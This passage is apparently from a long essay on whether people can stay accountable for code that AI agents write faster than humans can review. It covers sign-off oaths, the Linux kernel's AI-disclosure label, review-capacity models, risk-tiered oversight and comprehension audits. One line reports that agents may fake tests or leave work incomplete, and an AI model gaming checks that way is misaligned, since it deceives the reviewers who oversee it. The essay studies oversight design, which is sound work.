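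In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported six new studies, including a close repeat, with 1,235 participants, of one laboratory experiment, and found that signing at the top made no difference. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had started with very different mileages, which should not happen if an experimenter assigns people at random. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. About as many cars had supposedly covered 45,000 miles as 5,000, but hardly any had covered more than 50,000. The journal retracted the original paper that year. In 2023 Data Colada presented evidence that someone had also altered data from one of that paper's laboratory experiments.

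The failed replication tested where people sign. Everyone in the comparison signed something, so it doesn't show that signing has no effect. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld and colleagues tested whether people behave more honestly after making a commitment than after making none. More than 21,000 people played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the 21 oaths significantly raised honest payment, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the others had no clear effect.

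This suggests the wording of a commitment can matter. But people in the game knew how to be honest and only had to choose to be. A reviewer who signs "I have understood this change" may sincerely believe it and be wrong, and no oath would correct that. A signature is more likely to help with reviewers who know they haven't read the code.

Company accounts provide evidence from a setting with much higher stakes. Shortly before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, US regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts by August 2002. If investors had thought the signatures contained new information, share prices should have moved when companies filed them. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no significant reaction (*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, 2007). But Hirtle (2006) found that share prices rose for 42 bank holding companies, whose accounts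 are unusually hard for outsiders to judge.

These studies measured what investors thought of the signatures, while Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined what companies did. Managers can make profits look better through accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs before the cash moves and so involve judgement. They can also change the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending just before year-end. After 2002, companies manipulated accruals less and made more of these real changes. The total effect on honesty is unclear, because executives may have moved from a practice that would make their certificate false to one that hurt the company but left the accounts technically accurate.

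This can't all be attributed to the certificate, because the same law created a regulator for auditors, increased penalties and required tests of internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had made people more careful. Still, reviewers who have to certify that they opened every file may likewise open every file and do nothing more.

### Does a label on AI code help anyone?

A signature identifies the person responsible for the work. Many projects have also asked for a label showing whether AI helped make it, and the Linux kernel's experience shows how hard such labels are to get.

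Early in 2026 the kernel project began asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version. Some developers disliked giving AI companies free advertising in the project's history. Kicinski (2026), in *coding-assistants*, mentioned that he had set up his tools to strip the lines automatically. In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", and the project adopted the change.

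The senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman still defended the label in an exchange quoted by Koolstra (2026) in *Documentation*. When people complained that not everyone followed the rule, he suggested that the project get them to follow it. He did not mind if people made up a name for the tool, because he only wanted the signal. By October, however, he supported removing the label, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

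The numbers help to explain why. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by the news site LWN of 1,884 labelled changes out of 18,533 in one development cycle, or about 10%. At a meeting of maintainers on 8 October, one guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models.

Suppose that AI helped with 90% of the changes and that every label was truthful. Out of 100 changes, 10 would have a label, and 80 of the other 90 would also have involved AI. A reviewer who sees no label should lower their estimate of the chance that AI was involved from 90% to 89%. Even if AI helped with only half of the changes, 44% of the unlabelled ones would have involved it. Reviewers can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing label, though a label is still informative when present.

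The maintainers agreed to drop the labeling requirement, and the Linux kernel's current rules for AI assistants no longer mention it. Some contributors had not known about it, and others had left the label out for fear of a backlash. Their fear was reasonable, because the kernel's guidelines let maintainers reject generated patches or give them lower priority, so a contributor who admitted using AI could be worse off than one who kept quiet. In an experiment by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), 1,026 engineers evaluated the same code, and those who thought its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower.

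One maintainer half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" label instead, according to Linux Stans, and another said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Someone who would leave out an "Assisted-by" line, which could be an oversight, may hesitate to lie by adding a false "Not-assisted-by" line.

Stricter rules don't always produce complete labels. In the programming course that Pinto and colleagues studied, every commit had to state which agent had produced it and which specification it implemented, and the assignment counted for 30% of the grade. The median team included both labels on 69% of its commits, and three teams never included both. The share of the code that students said they had written was not associated with what their commits declared. In a survey of 111 practitioners by Kashif, Liang and Tahir (2025), 76.6% said they always or sometimes declared AI-generated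 code, and the rest said they never did. Some of those who didn't had changed the code so much that they saw no reason to, and others thought declaring it was unnecessary.

Projects differ on how much AI help requires a label. Brooks requires Fedora contributors to disclose AI use when they take a significant part of the work from a tool without changes. Someone who renames the variables could argue that the rule no longer applies. The kernel's guidelines cover any "meaningful amount" of generated content, including a file that someone later cleaned up by hand.

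A label might also give authors an excuse to check less, since they have warned the reviewer. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found a similar effect when advisers disclosed conflicts of interest. In its experiment, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Using AI is not a conflict of interest, so the comparison is loose. The kernel, LLVM and Fedora at least remove the formal excuse, because they hold contributors fully accountable with or without a label.

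Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in October that the project should care whether contributors understand their code, not which tools they used. In reply to a developer who wanted clear expectations about AI, he sarcastically suggested banning compilers too. But a maintainer can't see whether a contributor understands a patch, and knowing how the contributor made it helps the maintainer decide what to ask. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, had pointed out in July that even without the label, the kernel's guidelines would still include a request for contributors to disclose their tools.

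Those guidelines ask contributors to explain in the cover letter (the message that introduces a set of patches) which tools they used, what they asked the tools to do, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. This explanation takes longer to write than a label, and contributors can omit it just as easily, but a reviewer learns more from it. With such an explanation of the pharmacy's change, the colleague could have learned that the engineer had chosen the matching rule herself and that nobody had run the job on real patient records.

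## What can a person answer for when AI writes more than people can read?

A cover letter that explains a change helps only if the reviewer has time to read and check it. LLVM requires contributors to read everything they submit, which also works only if they can. Once agents produce changes faster than people can read them, a company has to decide what a person can still answer for.

### Authority without understanding

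Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that a person is responsible for a decision only if they have both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to make the decision. A reviewer has capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what a change does, why it does it and how it might fail. When a change goes ahead and nobody has both, Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a responsibility vacuum.

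Their model compares two rates. *G* is the number of changes that need approval in a given period, and *H* is the number that a person can properly verify in that period. If a reviewer has three hours a day and needs 20 minutes to verify each change, *H* is 9 changes a day. If agents submit 45 changes a day, *G* is five times *H*. A reviewer who approves them all has only four minutes for each, but the log will still show 45 approvals under the reviewer's name.

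Romanchuk and Bondar say that review gets gradually worse as *G* rises until, beyond some multiple of *H*, the reviewer has too little time to understand any of the changes and approves them because the tests passed. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or breaks a rule. After a failure, the reviewer can point to the tests, but the tests cover only what someone thought to specify.

The paper has no data, and it argues that a threshold must exist without estimating where it lies. It covers only decisions that are irreversible or high-stakes. The sharp threshold also depends on how reviewers spend their time. A reviewer with 45 changes could read nine of them properly and refuse to approve the other 36, and the company would then know which nine had a responsible person. Five reviewers could read all 45, so the limit matters only when a company adds agents faster than reviewers, and whoever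 made that choice can answer for it.

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that more automated tests make matters worse. They argue that checking whether a test has passed takes less time than reading code, so busy reviewers rely on the tests and gradually lose the habit of reading. The circuit-board and recruiter experiments make it plausible that reviewers would rely on the tests this way, but tests also catch defects. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of defects without tests, and relaxes enough to miss 45% once the company adds them. If the tests catch half of all defects, 22.5% now get through, slightly more than before. If they catch 60%, only 18% get through. Good tests can therefore reduce defects even as fewer people are able to explain the code.

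### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers estimate that using AI tools raised developers' output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers cannot tell how much of it was due to AI.

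The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table, calculated from the study's rounded figures, shows how human review changed for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
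| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on a much smaller share of the changes, but on more changes in total. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This fits the idea that people have a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. It does not support the sharp threshold, because commenting did not collapse when each reviewer's load doubled. However, comments are only a rough sign of care, and the company may not have reached the threshold.

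Although pull requests got less review, the share that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, which means someone noticed a problem and chose to remove the change rather than fix it. The slight drop is decent evidence that the company did not start merging a lot of obviously broken code.

Reverts don't capture defects that nobody has found, code that works but is hard to maintain, or faults that developers repair with a new change. If the pharmacy's engineers had corrected the matching rule after the accident, the correction would have counted as a bug fix, not a revert. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the records could not show whether the fixes repaired old or new faults. Reverts per developer also rose about 1.4-fold, so users may have encountered more bad changes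 even though each change was no more likely to be reverted.

Nor do reverts measure responsibility. Code can run for years without a revert while nobody at the company is able to explain it.

### Limiting changes to what people can read

A company could limit agents to as many changes as its staff can verify. At nine changes a day, the reviewer in the example could answer for every one. Romanchuk and Bondar agree that this would preserve individual responsibility, but the company would lose much of the speed it wanted from agents.

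That loss can be very large. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. At nine changes per reviewer per day, it would have needed about 280 reviewers in May and more than 3,300 in September. A company that can increase its output this much has a strong incentive not to set a limit.

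People can also easily evade a limit on the number of changes by making each one larger. The typical pull request at He's company grew from 35 to 61 lines even without a limit. A limit on reviewers' hours would be harder to evade. It could suit the pharmacy's patient records, where mistakes are dangerous and the company probably doesn't need dozens of changes a day.

### Reading only the risky changes

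A company can avoid slowing everything down by reserving human review for the changes most likely to cause serious harm. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) sets out a scheme for banks and other regulated companies. The scheme sorts tasks by whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the company can undo the change without harming them, and how sensitive the data is.

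For a function that the regulator singles out, such as approving loans, a person must approve the agent's plan before the agent writes any code and approve the result before release. For other code that affects customers, the agent writes and tests the change, and a person approves only the release. Internal tools are released automatically and monitored afterwards. Every level of the scheme requires evidence, such as test results, and the strictest also requires the reviewer's reasons.

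Kang estimates that companies that sort tasks by risk would keep 84% to 97% of the speed they get from unsupervised agents. The range is based on assumptions about how many tasks fall into each risk group and how much review slows them, not on results from a company that tried the scheme. One assumption is that 60% to 80% of tasks need no human approval. With 45 changes a day, exempting 60% leaves the reviewer 18 to read at ten minutes each, while exempting 80% leaves nine at the full 20 minutes each. In this example, sorting by risk therefore gives the reviewer enough time only if four out of five changes can safely go unread.

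The best objection is that someone has to recognise the risk before anyone has examined the code. An engineer could easily label the pharmacy's nightly job as internal because it tidies the company's own database. Under Kang's rules, the job would then be released without human approval, even though it handles personal data and a wrong merge could harm a patient before anyone could undo it. The mistake would be caught only if the software had low confidence in the label or could trace a connection to a function on the regulator's list. Kang acknowledges that confident but wrong labels can defeat the scheme.

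A good record can be misleading too. Kang lets a company move a type of task to lighter supervision after at least 20 consecutive releases without a problem, if it also meets several other conditions. But if one release in 50 causes harm, there is still a 67% chance that 20 in a row will be harmless.

Risk labels can also direct a reviewer's attention within a change. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with 17 developers to design a tool that marks how risky each file and line is. In a survey of 43 practitioners who saw an animated demonstration, 63% expected the tool to reduce their review effort. The survey did not test whether they would find more defects. The labels could help a reviewer who has four minutes, but they could also lead that reviewer to skip lines that seem safe. The students in the circuit-board experiment missed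 defects that their robot partner had left unmarked.

### Answering for a whole system

A person who can't answer for each of 45 changes might still answer for the system those changes belong to. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest naming someone responsible for the results of a batch or system, much as British banks name a senior manager for part of the business. That person could decide how many agents to run, which tests to require and when to stop a release, all of which one person can understand.

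But the owner may know no more about a particular change than anyone else does, in which case the company would have little more than a name to give an inquiry. Combining changes doesn't solve this by itself. In one episode from Manji's study, an engineer at Bashi AI approved eight related pull requests in ten minutes. An agent folded seven of them into the eighth in under a minute, and the engineer later approved the combined change, which covered 1,325 lines in 56 files. The record could not show how closely the engineer had examined it.

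*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing how well people understand the work they are responsible for. The paper divides work into "contributions", each of which has one purpose and may include hundreds of commits. Whoever directed a contribution and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, however much AI did. Independent auditors would select some contributions and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without help from AI, like a student defending a thesis.

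They would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they produced it. They would not have to explain things that nobody in the industry understands, such as the root causes of an AI model's behaviour. If they failed, they would have to stop work on the contribution, and on any release that depended on it, until they had corrected the failure. After repeated failures, their unit could lose its authority to release anything.

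This would give people a reason to understand their work before anything went wrong, because they wouldn't know which contribution the auditors would choose. It also wouldn't require one person to know everything, since a team passes if at least one member understands each key aspect. But this brings back part of the problem of many hands. In the version of the pharmacy case where the company bought a competitor, each project had people who understood it and could have passed its own audit, but the danger came from combining them.

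Romanchuk and Bondar mention a more extreme option, in which a company lets automated systems release changes and accepts liability for the results. An injured patient might still get compensation, but no individual would be responsible for any given change.

### Letting agents replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review. He does not expect people to catch subtle faults in hundreds of plausible lines, and he thinks requiring them to approve agents' code creates an appearance of safety and a growing queue of changes awaiting review. An agent can compare a change with the entire file, its history and all the tests, then try a fix. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of design, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

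Some evidence suggests that AI review agents find problems worth reporting. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) says the company's review agents reported an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines, and that its engineers largely agreed with the findings. Several agents search for bugs in parallel and then try to rule out false alarms, which takes about 20 minutes on average. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and they do not show how many defects the agents missed.

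Monperrus also relies on benchmarks in which agents repair faults that someone has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has reported. He accepts that an agent may silently approve a change it has misjudged, and that models from the same family may share blind spots. He suggests requiring several different models to agree, and training them to admit uncertainty.

Neither remedy helps much if the instructions are wrong. Three different agents might all have checked the pharmacy's code against the engineer's instructions and agreed that it was correct. An agent could have questioned the rule, and a more capable agent is more likely to do so.

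Review also teaches people about each other's code. Monperrus thinks agents can teach this instead by explaining changes on demand, though he admits that teams may lose some of the informal conversation that spreads knowledge. These explanations help only if somebody asks for them, and most developers probably won't ask when there are 45 changes a day.

### Asking for evidence instead of a reading

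People can sometimes find out whether code works without reading it. The engineers at Bashi preferred to test a change against something outside the diff. One gave the example of boundary values, the extreme inputs at which code often fails. The same engineer told Manji that review added little when they read the diff on its own, "like a model would".

At the pharmacy, someone from the database team could have picked 50 merged pairs of real records that differed in medicines or address, and looked at them in less time than a programmer would need to read nine hundred lines. In terms of Romanchuk and Bondar's model, a good check of this kind raises *H* because it lets a person learn in fewer minutes how a change might fail.

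The objection is that a test checks only for problems somebody thought of, as the pharmacy's own tests showed. Running the job on real records makes an unexpected problem easier to find, but only if the records contain an example of it. A test of the output would probably also miss code that leaks passwords or fails only on one day of the year.

Evidence that code works is weaker if the same agent produced both. Bodkin and colleagues list faked tests and incomplete work among the problems people may overlook in agents' output. A person therefore needs to choose the check, or at least run it somewhere the agent cannot alter. Choosing a good check requires knowledge of the system, and people may lose that knowledge if they stop reading the code altogether.

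### What AI laboratories say they do

AI laboratories face this problem earlier than most companies, and their accounts suggest they combine several of these answers. In March, Anthropic said its review agents commented on pull requests but did not approve them, because approval was "still a human call". GitHub's Copilot, by contrast, can now give approvals that count. Willison (2026), a programmer who interviewed two members of Anthropic's Claude Code team, reported in July that an assistant called Claude Tag was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. People still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code manually, which is a form of sorting by risk.

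By October, according to Manji, Anthropic was reporting that its engineers reviewed the intent of a change instead of every line. It had also moved automated testing to after the merge but before release. Reviewing intent would have been useful in the original pharmacy case, because the dangerous rule was in the engineer's instructions, where a colleague could have read it in a minute. It would have been less useful in the version where she asked the agent only to remove duplicate patients and it chose the rule itself, because her intent would have looked fine.

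Some staff describe even less reading. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These individual remarks do not show how either company handles its most sensitive changes, but they suggest that at least some people who direct agents' work would struggle to pass an audit of what the code does.

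### Where developers refuse to give AI autonomy

Many developers still want to approve what AI produces. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI involved, and sorted 1,535 responses about particular tasks by how much autonomy each allowed AI.

| The most autonomy the developer would accept | Share of responses |
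|---|---|
| AI does the work, but a person must approve it, or AI does less than that | 74% |
| AI decides and acts unless a person stops it | 10% |
| AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement | 16% |

Developers gave AI the least autonomy in mentoring, communication and design. They typically let AI make suggestions on design and planning but not do the work. They were more willing to hand over routine testing and security scans. They generally wanted a person to make the final decision in code reviews and security assessments before a merge. One developer said that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

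The more accountable developers felt for a task, the less willing they were to let AI produce the work, even if they kept final approval. Feeling accountable was not significantly associated with whether they would give up that approval. The survey covered one company, and what developers said they would accept may differ from what they do under pressure. At He's company, nearly a third of pull requests were going through without human review by the end of the study.

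Choudhuri and colleagues found that developers were more willing to let AI act without required approval when a task demanded more mental effort. If reviewing agents' code becomes more tiring as the queue grows, even the people who most want to keep the final say may become more willing to give it up.
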